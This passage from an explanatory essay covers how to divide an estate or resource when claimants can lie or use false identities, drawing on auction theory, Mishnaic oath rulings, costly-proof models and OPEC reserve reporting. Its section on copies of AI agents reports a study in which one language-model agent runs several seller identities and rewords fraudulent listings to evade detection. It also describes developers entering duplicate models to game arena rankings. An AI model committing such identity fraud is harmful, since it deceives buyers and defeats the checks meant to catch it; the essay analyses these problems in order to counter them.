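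Their main example uses the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, in which each winner pays the loss that its presence causes the other bidders. This makes truthful bidding the best policy when everyone bids under one name. Suppose a bidder values each of two items at 7, and a rival offers 12 for the pair and nothing for a single item. Under one name, the bidder wins both items and pays 12. If it instead bids under two names, offering 7 for one item under each, both names win. Each name's presence deprives the rival of a pair worth 12 to it but lets the other name win an item worth 7, so each name pays the difference of 5. The bidder pays 10 in total, 2 less than under one name.

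Yokoo and colleagues prove that no false-name-proof auction for combinations of items always gives the items to those who value them most. With the same numbers, two separate bidders who each value one item at 7 should beat the rival, who values the pair at 12. A truthful auction cannot charge either of them much more than 5, because a bidder who valued the item at just over 5 would also have won and would have paid no more than that. One person who wants both items could pose as these two bidders, so the auction cannot charge that person much more than 10 for the pair. But then someone who values the pair at 11 could claim to value it at 14, win, and pay about 10, even though the rival values it more.

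Guarding against false names restricts voting even more. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010), in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, describe the best false-name-proof rule for a choice between two options. If every vote is for the same option, that option wins. Otherwise, a coin toss decides, so even after a vote of 100 to one, each option has an even chance of winning.

### Why equal shares per head invite copies

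In a division, the weak point is anything paid per head. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, model a reward $R$ that goes in equal parts to every identity that turns up. ("Sybil" is the computer scientists' word for a false identity.) A participant who presents $x$ identities alongside $y$ from other people, at a cost of $c$ each, ends up with

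$$\frac{x}{x+y}\,R - cx$$

If the reward is 10, each identity costs 0.1 and there are three other identities, a claimant nets 2.4 with one identity and 3.8 with two. The claimant does best with 14 identities, netting 6.8.

If four participants all split their claims among multiple identities, each presents about 19 identities in equilibrium. Each still gets a quarter of the reward, but together they have spent three quarters of it on identities. A small increase in the cost of an identity doesn't reduce this spending. Doubling the cost to 0.2, for example, halves the number of identities but leaves the total spent unchanged. The cost has to be high enough to deter participants from presenting even a second identity, which requires a cost of 1.5 when there are four participants. If the first identity is free, honest participants then pay nothing.

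The estate game also ended in equal shares per claimant, so any creditor who could file under several names would have the same reason to do it.

When identities are free to create and nobody knows how many real participants there are, Mazorra Roig and Della Penna suggest reducing the total reward as more identities appear. The best rule of this type pays each of $n$ identities $R/2^{n-1}$, where $R$ is the full reward. Adding a second identity halves what each one receives, so its owner gains nothing. Honest participants also receive much less under this rule. Four of them would share 5 out of a reward of 10, and ten would share about 0.2.

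Another option is to divide the reward in proportion to the money each participant locks up as a deposit. Splitting a deposit among several names does not make it larger, so a participant gains nothing by using false names. This is the proportional rule applied to deposits instead of claims, and it favours whoever has the most money.

### Copies of AI agents

AI agents make extra identities even easier to create, since one operator can run many copies of the same model. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to about 17,000 people. That is nearly 90 agents per person, although running several agents is not in itself deceptive. *AgentValve* (2026) reports more than 550,000 agent identities registered in blockchain-based AI markets by October 2026. These markets are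 moving towards letting anyone register an agent without permission from a central operator. ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents and tracking their reputations, lists manipulation through false identities among its security risks.

AI developers compete in arenas, which rank models by users' votes on their answers. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) proves that, in a large enough arena, a developer with a competitive model gains by entering another copy of it. The votes are a noisy measure of quality, so each copy gives the developer another chance to rank first.

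One remedy is to count similar participants as one. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (2026) studies weights that copying cannot increase. When participants fall into clearly separate clusters of copies, each cluster gets the same weight and its members share it. In the estate game, eight outsiders who filed alongside two real creditors took 80 of the 100. If the eight were copies of a single outsider, equal shares per cluster would cut this to 33.3. The outsider would still profit from a fabricated claim but would gain nothing more by copying it.

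The clusters are hard to find. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), which is about pooling evidence rather than dividing money, points out that identical reports can come from independent observers and very different ones from a single source, and proves that the two cases can't always be told apart from the reports alone. An agent that wants to avoid detection can make its copies look different. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) studies this kind of fraud in a marketplace where one language-model agent runs several seller identities and words their equally fraudulent listings differently.

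Checking who owns each agent avoids judging by appearances. The older methods that Conitzer and Yokoo review include puzzles that people can solve and programs can't, which don't help when the legitimate participants are programs. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes tying every agent to a verified legal entity, so that new identities carry a real cost and someone is accountable for them. This would stop an operator from registering thousands of agents as if they were unrelated, but it would not stop the bank with subsidiaries, because one owner can control several legal entities.

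The organiser may not need to check everyone's identity. In *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness* (2007), Conitzer considers a procedure that tests whether selected sets of reports all came from different agents, and discards some of the reports if they did not. He works out when this is enough to remove any gain from using several names.

A market's rules can also settle in advance what a copy is entitled to. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) compares three ways to treat an agent's copy of itself. The market can admit the copy as a new supplier with its own duties and pay. It can license the copied skill without admitting a new participant, so that a temporary program does the work and then disappears. Or it can recognise the copy as a successor that shares one duty with the original, so that whichever does the task is paid and the duty ends for both.

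Of the three treatments, only the first would let copying create additional claimants to an estate. The other two would keep one claim however many copies exist, which is right if the copies merely repeat a debt already owed to the original. But if a copy has done separate work for the bankrupt firm, a rule that ignored that work would underpay the copy's owner. A proportional division can handle both cases by adding up the work done, provided that someone can verify the amounts.

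## Oaths and forfeits in the Mishnah

Courts sometimes have to divide property when nobody can verify who is owed what. The Mishnah, a collection of rabbinic rulings from around 200 CE, contains two such disputes in its tractate Bava Metzia. In one, two people hold the same garment and each claims all of it, and the rabbis required oaths. In the other, two people have left money with the same keeper and each claims the larger deposit. Rabbi Yose wanted to pay nobody until the truth came out. The Talmud combines the Mishnah with the debates of later rabbis, who openly discuss how each ruling would affect a liar.

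### The garment

Two people come to court holding a garment, and each claims to have found it and to own all of it. In Hadran's translation of the Mishnah, *Bava Metzia 2*, each swears to owning at least half, and they divide it. If one claims all of it and the other claims half, only half is in dispute. The first swears to owning at least three quarters and the second at least one quarter, and they receive those shares. If the parties accept each other's claims or have witnesses, they divide the garment without an oath. This passage is the source of the contested-garment rule, which Zumer and colleagues find is the best rule for two claimants when claims are costly to support.

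Both parties must be holding the garment. If only one is, the other has to bring proof, and on one reading in Sefaria's *Bava Metzia 6a*, clinging to the edge doesn't count as holding it. A false claimant therefore has to get hold of the garment first, which keeps the number of false claimants small, whereas in the estate game any outsider could file a claim and collect a share.

Rav Huna, a later rabbi, gave the exact wording of the oath. In the translation on Sefaria (*Bava Metzia 5b*), each party swears "that I have a claim to it" and "that I do not have a claim to less than half of it". Without the first part, someone who owned none of the garment could truthfully swear the second, meaning that they had no share at all, not even one smaller than half. The rabbis rejected the simpler oath "all of it is mine" because the court was not going to award the whole garment, and "half of it is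 mine" because it would undermine the party's original claim to all of it.

The oath needs explaining, because each party already holds half of the garment and leaves with half. Rabbi Yohanan says the sages introduced it to stop people from seizing other people's garments and saying "It is mine". Without the oath, anyone who grabbed the end of a stranger's garment could expect to keep half.

The rabbis also imagined how someone might justify such a seizure to themselves. If the garment was lost property, the claimant might reason that the real finder loses nothing by sharing it, because it wasn't the finder's before. If both parties had paid a shopkeeper for it, the claimant might reason that they need it now and the other can buy another. These are the excuses of fairly ordinary people, and an oath is more likely to stop them than to stop a hardened thief.

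### Does an oath stop a liar?

The rabbis raised the objection that a person who would steal would also swear falsely. They answered that being suspect about money does not make someone suspect about oaths. Abaye, another rabbi, suggested that the suspect might vaguely remember lending the other party money long ago and be keeping the property in case the memory is right. Rav Sheshet, son of Rav Idi, explained that such a person might still refuse to swear because they could return the property if they turned out to be wrong but could never take back an oath.

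This explains the behaviour of people who are unsure of their claim. It is less helpful for explaining people who know their claim is false, because an oath deters them only if they regard perjury as worse than theft. Rabbinic courts tried to strengthen that belief. According to Hadran's *Shevuot 39*, a court warned a defendant about the gravity of false swearing before administering an oath.

Modern experiments suggest that oaths have some effect. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025) tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States, who played an online tax game with real incentives. Ten of the oaths significantly improved compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The experiment is only a rough guide to how well the rabbis' oath worked, because the players promised to be honest before they acted, while the Mishnah's litigants swore to something that had already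 happened, in front of the person they might be cheating.

Suppose the garment is worth 100 and A found it alone. If B grabs it and claims all of it, B gets 50 but has to swear falsely. The oath deters B only if B would rather give up 50 than commit perjury. A can swear truthfully, so the oath doesn't penalize the honest party. But if B swears anyway, A still loses half the garment.

The oath covers only what a party receives, which can be less than what it claims. Suppose A and B picked up the garment together, so each is entitled to half. If both claim all of it, each receives half and swears to owning half, and both oaths are true even though both claims were inflated. If only A exaggerates and B claims half, A receives three quarters and must swear falsely to owning that much. The oath penalises exaggeration only when it gets someone more than their entitlement.

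### The deposit

In the second case, two people leave 100 and 200 dinars with the same keeper, and each later claims the 200. Under the majority ruling (Sefaria, *Bava Metzia 37a*), the keeper gives each of them 100, and the remaining 100 stays in safekeeping "until Elijah comes". Elijah is the prophet whose return will resolve such doubts. *Searching for Elijah the Prophet* (Kotler, 2023) explains that some medieval authorities took the phrase literally, while Isaiah di Trani took it to mean until the truth is discovered. Maimonides wrote that the money stays with the keeper forever unless one depositor admits that it belongs to the other.

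Rabbi Yose objected, "If so, what did the swindler lose?" He wanted the whole 300 to stay in safekeeping. He made the same objection in a case with two vessels, one worth 100 and the other 1,000, where both depositors claimed the more valuable one. The majority would give one depositor the small vessel, sell the large one, pay the other depositor 100 from the proceeds and hold back the remaining 900. Rabbi Yose would hold back both vessels.

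The keeper doesn't have to make up the difference. Rava, a later rabbi, explains that the depositors handed over their money in one bundle, so the keeper can argue that he had no reason to be suspicious when they trusted each other. If they had brought separate bundles, he should have noted whose was whose. Torah in Motion's *Bava Metzia 37*, a modern commentary, says he would then have to pay 200 to each. The honest depositor would recover everything, and the liar would gain 100 at the keeper's expense.

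The table compares the three rulings, assuming that the honest party sticks to a true claim and the truth never comes out. In the garment case, the garment is worth 100 and the honest party found it alone.

| Ruling | Liar's payoff from telling the truth | Liar's payoff from lying | Honest party's payoff if the other lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garment, divided on oath | 0 | 50, with a false oath | 50 |
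| Deposit, majority | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Deposit, Rabbi Yose | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Rabbi Yose pointed out that the liar has nothing to lose under the majority's ruling. Under his own ruling, the liar loses 100. But the court doesn't know which depositor is lying, so it has to withhold both depositors' money to withhold the liar's. The honest depositor then loses 200, twice as much as the liar.

### When withholding everything works

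Rabbi Yose's remedy relies on the honest depositor holding out. If the liar won't back down, the honest depositor can end the deadlock by falsely admitting to having deposited only 100. The keeper then pays 100 to the honest depositor and 200 to the liar. The honest depositor gains 100 by doing this, because Rabbi Yose's ruling otherwise leaves them with nothing. They would have no reason to do it under the majority's ruling, which already gives them 100. Torah in Motion raises the possibility of a false admission and adds that the honest depositor would lose their reputation as well as their money.

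So the remedy turns a lie that gains nothing into a gamble. Let $q$ be the probability that the honest depositor gives in. If the dispute otherwise stays unresolved, the liar receives $200q$ on average, compared with 100 for telling the truth. A liar who cares only about the average payoff is deterred if $q$ is below one half. More generally, if the liar deposited $s$ and the honest party deposited a larger amount $L$, the remedy deters when

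$$q < \frac{s}{L}$$

For the vessels, $s/L$ is one tenth, so lying is profitable if the honest owner concedes more than one time in ten. The remedy is weakest when the liar has little at stake and a lot to gain.

Rabbi Yose's rule works best when the honest depositor can afford to wait and the liar knows it. If the honest depositor needs the money for food or rent, the liar can wait for them to give in and falsely admit to the smaller deposit. A good chance of finding evidence helps, because it gives the honest depositor a reason to hold out. But it also reduces the liar's risk, because Rabbi Yose only withholds the money and mentions no fine, so the liar would presumably get the 100 back when the truth came out.

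The court also has to withhold the money as it said it would. Once both parties have refused to back down, a judge will be tempted to release 100 to each, since neither disputes that the other deposited at least that much. A liar who expects this has nothing to lose, just as under the majority's ruling.

The liar has no stronger financial reason to give in first than the honest depositor does. If one party holds out, the other receives 100 by giving in and nothing by holding out too, whichever of them is telling the truth. *Magical Implementation* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2024) studies how a judge could identify the cheater by finding some asymmetry between the two sides. In the biblical Judgement of Solomon, where two women claim the same baby, economists have assumed that the true mother would pay more to keep it. But 200 dinars are worth the same to either depositor, apart from differences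 in wealth, which don't show who is honest.

Glazer and Rubinstein also give an example in which one lie would be easier to invent than another. Two exam invigilators overhear a whisper to a student. The one who dislikes the student reports hearing "α = 3", and the one who likes the student reports hearing "solve the equation α + 1 = 4 first". Neither has seen the exam, which contains that equation. The first invigilator could have worked out the answer from a whispered equation, but the second could hardly have guessed the equation from a whispered answer, so the second is more believable. A judge can't compare the depositors' statements in this way, because each depositor says "the 200 is mine", which a liar can say as easily as an honest person.

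### Spite and extortion

Torah in Motion suggests that the majority may have worried that too many people would give up 100 to make a neighbour lose 200. This objection to Rabbi Yose's remedy is weaker than it looks, because under the majority's ruling a spiteful depositor can make the other lose 100 without losing anything. Rabbi Yose's remedy doubles the damage, but the spiteful depositor also loses 100. In the case of the vessels, it raises the possible damage only from 900 to 1,000, and the spiteful depositor again loses 100. The remedy therefore discourages mild spite and makes things worse only when someone hates the other party enough to give up 100.

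Extortion is a more serious problem, because the liar can offer to tell the truth for a private payment. Under the majority's ruling, his admission is worth 100 to the honest depositor, because it releases the disputed 100. Under Rabbi Yose's ruling, it is worth 200 to the honest depositor and also releases the liar's own 100, so both have more reason to settle. If the two bargain as equals, each ends up with 150 under either ruling, which is 50 more than the liar deposited.

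A court that wanted to keep Rabbi Yose's deterrent would have to prevent such deals. For the deposit, Maimonides' legal code mentions only an admission as a way to release the money. But when two people identify the same lost object equally well, Kotler notes, the code also allows them to compromise. This gets the object back into use, but it also lets a false claimant hold out for a share.

### Why the rabbis treated the cases differently

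According to Hadran's *Bava Metzia 3*, the Talmud explains that one of the depositors is certainly lying, while the two people holding the garment may both be honest. They may have picked it up at the same moment, in which case each owns half. Even Rabbi Yose could therefore accept the garment ruling, since withholding the garment might punish two innocent people.

The same distinction explains why the majority doesn't split the disputed 100 dinars. That money belongs entirely to one depositor, so splitting it would certainly give 50 dinars of the honest depositor's money to the liar, whereas dividing the garment may give both parties exactly what they are owed.

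The rabbis also considered a second explanation, based on what the liar has to lose. Withholding a deposit puts pressure on the liar because part of the money belongs to them. Someone who grabs a found garment has put nothing in and loses nothing if the court locks it away. In that case $s$ is zero in the condition above, so withholding cannot deter a purely fabricated claim. The rabbis rejected this as the general explanation because the garment ruling also covers purchases, where both parties have paid and so have something to lose.

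Ben Nannas, a rabbi of the Mishnah, objected to making two people swear when one of the oaths must be false. The garment oath avoids this problem because both parties can truthfully swear to half if they picked up the garment together. But if both depositors swore that the 200 was theirs, one of them would certainly be committing perjury.

His objection comes from a case in which an employer tells a storekeeper to give a labourer food in place of wages. The storekeeper says he did, and the labourer denies it. Although one of them must be lying, the majority lets both swear and collect from the employer. The later rabbis ask why the court doesn't take the money from the employer and withhold it, as in the deposit case. They answer that each party dealt with the employer and may ignore the other's oath. The employer could have told the storekeeper to hand over the food in front of witnesses,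 but didn't. Both parties are therefore paid in full, including the liar, and the oath is the only deterrent to lying.

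## A court that makes claims costly to prove

An oath costs an honest party no money. Most modern courts rely on evidence and penalties instead, and evidence is expensive even for honest creditors, who have to find documents and pay a lawyer. If proving a claim costs too little, creditors will exaggerate, and if it costs too much, they won't prove everything they are owed. Zumer and colleagues work out which division rules allow a cost that avoids both problems.

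In their model, each unit of the true part of a claim costs the claimant $p^T$, and each unit of the false part costs $p^F$, which is at least as much. A claimant with entitlement $c_i^*$ who claims $c_i$ and receives the award $x_i$ ends up with

$$x_i - p^T \min(c_i, c_i^*) - p^F \max(c_i - c_i^*, 0)$$

The false-claim rate includes expected fines. If a court catches one false claim in ten, a fine of five times the false amount adds 0.5 to the rate. The model assumes that the entitlements add up to more than the estate and nobody may claim more than the whole estate.

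### When honesty is a best response

The marginal gain from a claim is how much the award rises when the claimant claims one more unit. A claimant who already claims their full entitlement pays $p^F$ for the next unit, so they will exaggerate if the marginal gain is larger than $p^F$. Dropping the last true unit saves them $p^T$, so they will drop it if the marginal gain is smaller than $p^T$.

The court sets its rates before it knows the estate or the entitlements, so neither temptation may arise in any possible case. Write $g_{\min}$ and $g_{\max}$ for the smallest and largest marginal gains that a rule ever produces when claims exceed the estate. Honesty is then always a best response exactly when

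$$p^T \le g_{\min} \quad \text{and} \quad p^F \ge g_{\max}$$

These conditions also rule out bigger lies. A large exaggeration is a series of small ones, each of which costs at least as much as it adds to the award. A large understatement is likewise a series of small cuts, each of which loses at least as much award as it saves in costs. If the claim falls so low that the estate covers all the claims, the rule pays every claim in full, so cutting another unit loses a whole unit of award and saves at most half a unit in costs.

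In the running example, with entitlements of 80 and 40, the contested-garment rule gives B half a unit for every extra unit claimed, so overclaiming by 60 gains B 30. At a false-claim rate of 0.4, this costs B 24, leaving a net gain of 6. At a rate of 0.6, it costs B 36, leaving a net loss of 6. At 0.5, B breaks even, so honesty is a best response but not the only one.

Under the proportional rule, the marginal gain from claiming more depends on the claims. With honest claims, it is 0.28 for A and 0.56 for B. If true claims cost 0.4 per unit to prove, A does better by claiming only 60, which reduces its award by 6.7 but saves 8. If false claims cost 0.5 per unit, B won't claim 100, because the false part would cost 30 and add only 22.2 to its award, but it can still profit slightly by adding 6 or 7 false units.

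### What each rule requires

The table gives the costs at which each rule keeps everyone honest in every possible case with $N$ claimants.

| Rule | True claims may cost at most | False claims must cost at least |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0 | 1 |
| Equal awards | 0 | 1 |
| Equal losses, three or more claimants | 0 | $1 - 1/N$ |
| Contested garment, two claimants | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| TAL-1/N | $1/N$ | $1 - 1/N$ |

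The first three rules work only if honest proof is free. (For equal losses, the paper's introduction gives a false-claim rate of 1, but its theorem proves the lower figure in the table.)

The proportional rule fails when claims are very unequal. If one creditor claims 100 and the other claims 1, the last unit of the large claim adds only 0.01 to the first creditor's award, so that creditor won't pay much to prove it. A creditor who claims 2 when the others claim 99 in total gains 0.97 from the last unit, so only a false-claim rate close to 1 deters padding.

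The equal awards rule pays each claim in full up to a common amount and nothing beyond it. In the example, A receives 60, so the last 20 units of its claim add nothing to its award, and A will leave them out if they cost anything to prove.

The equal-losses rule can leave a small creditor with nothing. If the claims are 100, 100 and 10, and the two large creditors get 50 each, the third gets nothing and has no reason to prove its claim. A creditor who receives something gains $1 - 1/k$ from another unit of claim, where $k$ is the number of creditors being paid, because the extra unit raises the shortfall by one unit, which the $k$ creditors share equally.

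Zumer and colleagues consider an understated claim as undesirable as a false one, but some understatements do little harm. When A leaves out its last 20 units under equal awards, the division stays the same and A saves money. Under the proportional rule, if true claims cost 0.1 per unit, a creditor entitled to 100 who faces one entitled to 10 would claim only 90, which would reduce its award from 90.9 to 90.

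The requirements are also strict because they cover every possible case. If a court knew that the entitlements were 80 and 40, it could use the proportional rule with a true-claim rate of up to 0.28 and a false-claim rate of 0.56 or more. The contested-garment rule is most useful to a court that must set its rates without knowing the entitlements.

### The rule with the widest range

No rule without sudden jumps in its awards can improve on the result in the last line of the table. A simple example with three claimants and an estate of 100 shows why.

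Suppose all three claim 100. At least one of them gets no more than 33.3. That claimant would have received nothing for a claim of zero, so it gained on average at most a third of a unit for each unit it claimed. The marginal gain must therefore have been a third or less at some point between 0 and 100, and the true-claim rate can't be higher than a third.

Suppose all three claim 50. At least one gets 33.3 or more, which is two thirds of a unit per unit claimed. The marginal gain must reach two thirds at some point, so the false-claim rate can't be lower than that. With $N$ claimants, the same argument gives $1/N$ and $1 - 1/N$.

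For two claimants, both limits are one half, and only the contested-garment rule reaches them. For more claimants, Zumer and colleagues show that TAL-1/N does. This rule belongs to the same family as the Talmud rule. Write $\theta$ for the parameter that sets the family's switching point and $C$ for the total claimed. Each rule in the family awards

$$x_i = \begin{cases} \min(\theta c_i, \lambda) & \text{if } E \le \theta C \\ \max(\theta c_i, c_i - \lambda) & \text{if } E > \theta C \end{cases}$$

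where $\lambda$ is again whatever makes the awards add up to the estate. TAL-1/N sets $\theta$ to $1/N$. Since no claim can exceed the estate, the total claimed is at most $N$ times the estate, and the second line is enough:

$$x_i = \max\left(\frac{c_i}{N},\; c_i - \lambda\right)$$

TAL-1/N follows the equal-losses rule, so everyone falls short of their claim by the same amount, except that nobody gets less than $1/N$ of what they claim. For claims of 100, 100 and 10, it awards 48.3, 48.3 and 3.3. The smallest creditor now gets a third of a unit for each unit it proves, so it will prove its whole claim if proving each unit costs less than that.

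With two claimants, the minimum never matters and the rule is the same as the contested-garment rule. It is an open question whether any rule outside the family reaches the same limits for three or more claimants.

Even the widest range becomes narrow when there are many claimants. With ten, true claims must cost at most 0.1 per unit and false ones at least 0.9. With a hundred, the figures are 0.01 and 0.99, so a false claim must cost at least 99 times as much as a true one. A court that can make false claims only five times as expensive as true ones can't guarantee honesty under any rule with more than six claimants.

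### What honest claimants pay

A court can raise the cost of lying by demanding more evidence, but honest claimants then have to produce it too. Zumer and colleagues allow for this by letting the true-claim rate rise with the false-claim rate. When everyone is honest, the creditors' combined payoff is the estate minus what they spend on proof:

$$E - p^T (c_1^* + \dots + c_N^*)$$

The false-claim rate must be at least $1 - 1/N$ under every rule, so honest claimants must bear at least the cost of proof that comes with that rate. TAL-1/N lets the court keep the cost of proof at this minimum, so it gives the highest combined payoff of any rule that keeps claimants honest.

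Suppose true claims cost a fifth as much as false ones. Under the contested-garment rule, the court can set the false-claim rate at 0.5, which makes the true-claim rate 0.1. A gets 70 and spends 8, keeping 62, while B gets 30 and spends 4, keeping 26.

This is the best of the honest results, but a court that cared only about the combined payoff would require no proof. Both creditors would then claim 100, as in the estate game, and receive 50 each. Compared with that, requiring proof makes A better off by 12 and B worse off by 24, and the remaining 12 goes to lawyers and documents. A benefits only if the true-claim rate is below 0.25. Between 0.25 and 0.5, both creditors still claim honestly, but both would be better off without the proof requirement. If two creditors are each entitled to the whole estate, a rate of 0.5 means that each spends 50 to collect 50.

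A better argument for requiring proof is that a high enough false-claim rate keeps away the outsiders who took most of the estate when claims needed no proof. But the court has to count everyone who might file. If there are ten such people, it needs a rate of 0.9 to be sure of deterring them all.

### How much depends on the assumptions

A court cannot easily check the assumption that entitlements exceed the estate, because it does not yet know the entitlements. If the estate covers every entitlement, a creditor can falsely claim any surplus and receive all of it under any of these rules. At a false-claim rate of 0.5, the false claim costs the creditor only half of what it brings in.

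A cautious court would therefore set the false-claim rate at 1 or more under every rule. The contested-garment rule would then lose its advantage of needing a lower penalty than the proportional rule, but it would keep its other advantage of allowing honest proof to cost up to half a unit per unit claimed.

The results also depend on costs being proportional to claims. Penalties that rise steeply with the size of the lie stop big lies but leave modest padding profitable. Suppose a false claim of $f$ costs $f^2/100$. B's false claim of 60 then costs 36, the same as at a constant rate of 0.6, and still isn't worthwhile. But a false claim of 25 costs only 6.25 and brings in 12.5.

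A flat filing fee can deter valid claims. A fee of 4 would keep out the creditor entitled to 10 in the earlier example, because its award is only 3.3. And if lawyers take a third of the award instead of charging by the size of the claim, their fees don't deter anyone, because the client keeps two thirds of every extra unit awarded, whether the claim is true or false.

Limiting claims to the size of the estate makes sense in disputes over who owns an object, but less sense for loans, since a firm can owe one bank far more than it has left. If the estate is 100 and two banks have lent 200 and 100, the limit reduces the first bank's claim to 100, and each bank gets 50. Zumer and colleagues leave larger claims for future work and note that the contested-garment rule's constant marginal gain depends on this limit.

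Finally, the model covers only one claimant changing its claim at a time. Under TAL-1/N, two of three creditors entitled to 40 each can gain 3.3 by merging, just as they can under equal losses. They have not lied about the amounts and pay no more for proof, so the false-claim rate doesn't deter them.

Other agreements are harmless. With a true-claim rate of 0.1, A and B could agree to claim 70 and 30 instead of 80 and 40. They would receive the same awards and save 2 on proof. The agreement would have to be binding, because each could gain by going back to its full claim. In practice, this would be an out-of-court settlement.

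### Choosing whom to check

In the model of Zumer and colleagues, every claimant has to prove every unit. A court or agency could save money by checking only some claims, and economists have studied how to choose which ones to check. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) began this work with a contract between two people, one of whom has an uncertain income that the other can't see without an expensive audit.

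Without an audit, the payment can't depend on the income, because the person who knows the income would always report whatever made the payment smallest. So the contract sets a fixed payment, and an audit takes place only if that person asks for one. For example, a borrower might owe 40 when an audit costs 5. If the borrower's income is 60, they pay the 40. If it is 20, they ask for an audit, spend 5 on it and hand over at most 15. This looks like an ordinary loan with the possibility of bankruptcy.

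The same model explains why insurance policies often exclude small losses. Checking a claim costs money, so a policy can do better by paying only for losses above some level. Townsend also shows that auditing at random can be better for both sides than auditing every time someone reports a low income, and he calls this a major criticism of the simpler contract.

With several claimants, the person dividing the resource can compare their reports and decide which to check. In *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) study this for something that can't be split, such as a job or a research grant. They assume that all the candidates want it and that nobody can pay for it.

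Suppose a government has to build a hospital in one of two towns, X and Y. Each town knows how much the hospital would benefit it, but the government knows only that each town's benefit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The government can spend 8 to find out a town's true benefit.

The government could always check the higher report and build in that town if the report was true. Neither town could then win by lying. The better of the two sites is worth 66.7 on average, so the government would get 58.7 on average after paying for the check.

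The government can do better by making X the default. If both towns report less than 8, a check costs more than the hospital is worth, so the government can build in X without checking. X then gets the hospital whenever Y reports less than 8, whatever X itself reports, because X is the default if its report is also below 8 and the better site if its report is higher. X therefore has no reason to lie when Y reports less than 8, and the government doesn't need to check X's report.

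The government can save more by raising the level that Y has to reach. Suppose Y truthfully reports 40. If the government builds in X without checking, it gets 50 on average. If it compares the two towns and checks the higher report, it gets 58 on average and pays 8, which also leaves 50. Below 40, comparing them isn't worth the cost, and above 40 it is. The final procedure is:

1. If Y reports less than 40, build in X without checking.
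2. If Y reports more than 40, check whichever town reported the higher figure.
3. Build there if the report is true, and in the other town if it is false.

The government now gets 60.8 on average and pays for a check 60 percent of the time. Neither town can gain by lying, even if it knows what the other has reported. Y can get past 40 with a false report, but it can't win without a check. When Y's report is low, X wins whatever it reports, and when Y's report is high, X can't win without a check. Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that no other procedure gives the government more on average, and that only procedures of the same kind do equally well.

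The procedure has some awkward effects. If X's true figure is 5 and Y's is 39, X still gets the hospital. Y may also suspect the government is biased, and both towns would rather be the default. The harder a town is to check, the more likely the government is to choose it as the default, so a town can benefit from keeping poor records.

Fines reduce the amount of checking needed. If a town caught lying has to pay a fine worth as much to it as the hospital, checking half of the time is enough to deter lying. The cost of a check to an honest town does not affect the procedure, provided that it is smaller than the value of the hospital and every town values the hospital equally. An honest town that passes the check wins a whole hospital. With the estate, by contrast, any cost of honest proof can lead creditors to understate their claims under the proportional rule, because a creditor who proves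 one more unit may gain almost nothing.

Sometimes claims are easy to check but punishment is weak. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) models an organiser who learns the winner's true value for free after awarding a prize, but can take back only part of the prize. If the prize goes to the highest claim, everyone makes the highest possible claim, as in the estate game. Someone with a low value has almost no chance of winning honestly, so even part of the prize is worth lying for. Once they lie, people with higher values have to lie as well.

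The remedy is to give people with low values a reasonable chance of winning. If a liar loses 60 percent of the prize, an honest person's chance must always be at least 40 percent of the chance of someone who makes the strongest claim. When there are few candidates, the organiser can do this by limiting how high or low a claim may be and choosing whoever claims the most. When there are many, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk recommend a shortlist that includes everyone above some level and a random selection of those below it. The organiser then picks the winner from the shortlist at random.

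A shortage of inspectors creates a similar problem. Suppose a government has ten work permits and can check only four applicants. If it gave all ten to the applicants with the highest reported scores and checked four of them at random, a liar who received a permit would escape the check six times out of ten. Erlanson and Kleiner (2024), in *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification*, find that the government should award some permits on merit and hold a lottery for the rest, so that an honest applicant with a low score has as good a chance in the lottery as by lying. Unlike the hospital procedure, this works only if applicants don't know too much about each other. Someone who knew there were more than ten very strong applicants would expect no permits to be left for the lottery, and so would lie.

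What claimants know about each other can also help the person dividing the money. In *Feasible Implementation of Taxation Methods*, Dagan, Serrano and Volij consider a tax agency that doesn't know people's incomes but can ask every taxpayer to report everyone's income. If the taxpayers know one another's incomes, and the agency can rule out reports that are too high, it can carry out any method of dividing the tax burden. The agency doesn't need a full audit because it can rely mostly on what the taxpayers know about one another. A court might be able to use creditors' knowledge in a similar way when they all dealt with the same small firm. But if each taxpayer knows only their own income, the agency can't carry out any tax method this way.

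## Oil quotas set by reserves and by audited capacity

The models of proof and checking assume that claimants can't escape the ruling. Governments that share out an oil market can, because any of them may leave the group. The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), which five countries founded in Baghdad in 1960, tries to support the price of oil by limiting how much its members produce. In the terms of a claims problem, the estate is the total output the group allows, and each member's quota is its award. (The group also chooses the size of the estate, which a bankruptcy court can't do.)

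In the 1980s, OPEC quotas came to depend partly on each member's oil reserves, which the members reported themselves. In November 2025, OPEC+, a wider alliance that includes Russia, agreed to base quotas on production capacity instead and to have outside firms assess it.

### Reserves that rose without discoveries

A country's proved reserves are the oil it can be reasonably sure of extracting from known fields at current prices and with current methods. Ali Hussain, a researcher at OPEC from 1981 to 1986, lists the sudden increases in reported reserves during the 1980s in *Market gives OPEC opportunity to improve oil reserves data* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2005). The table shows these increases in billions of barrels. The last two columns show a later period in which each country's reported reserves hardly changed, and how much oil it pumped in that period.

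| Country | Year of increase | Increase | Later level | Pumped meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 1984 | 26 | 96.5 (1991–2002) | 7.8 |
| United Arab Emirates | 1986 | 64 | 98.1 (1987–95) | 6.7 |
| Iran | 1986 | 34 | 92.9 (1986–93) | 8.3 |
| Iraq | 1987 | 28 | 100 (1987–95) | 4.3 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1988 | 85 | about 261 (1991–97) | 20.9 |

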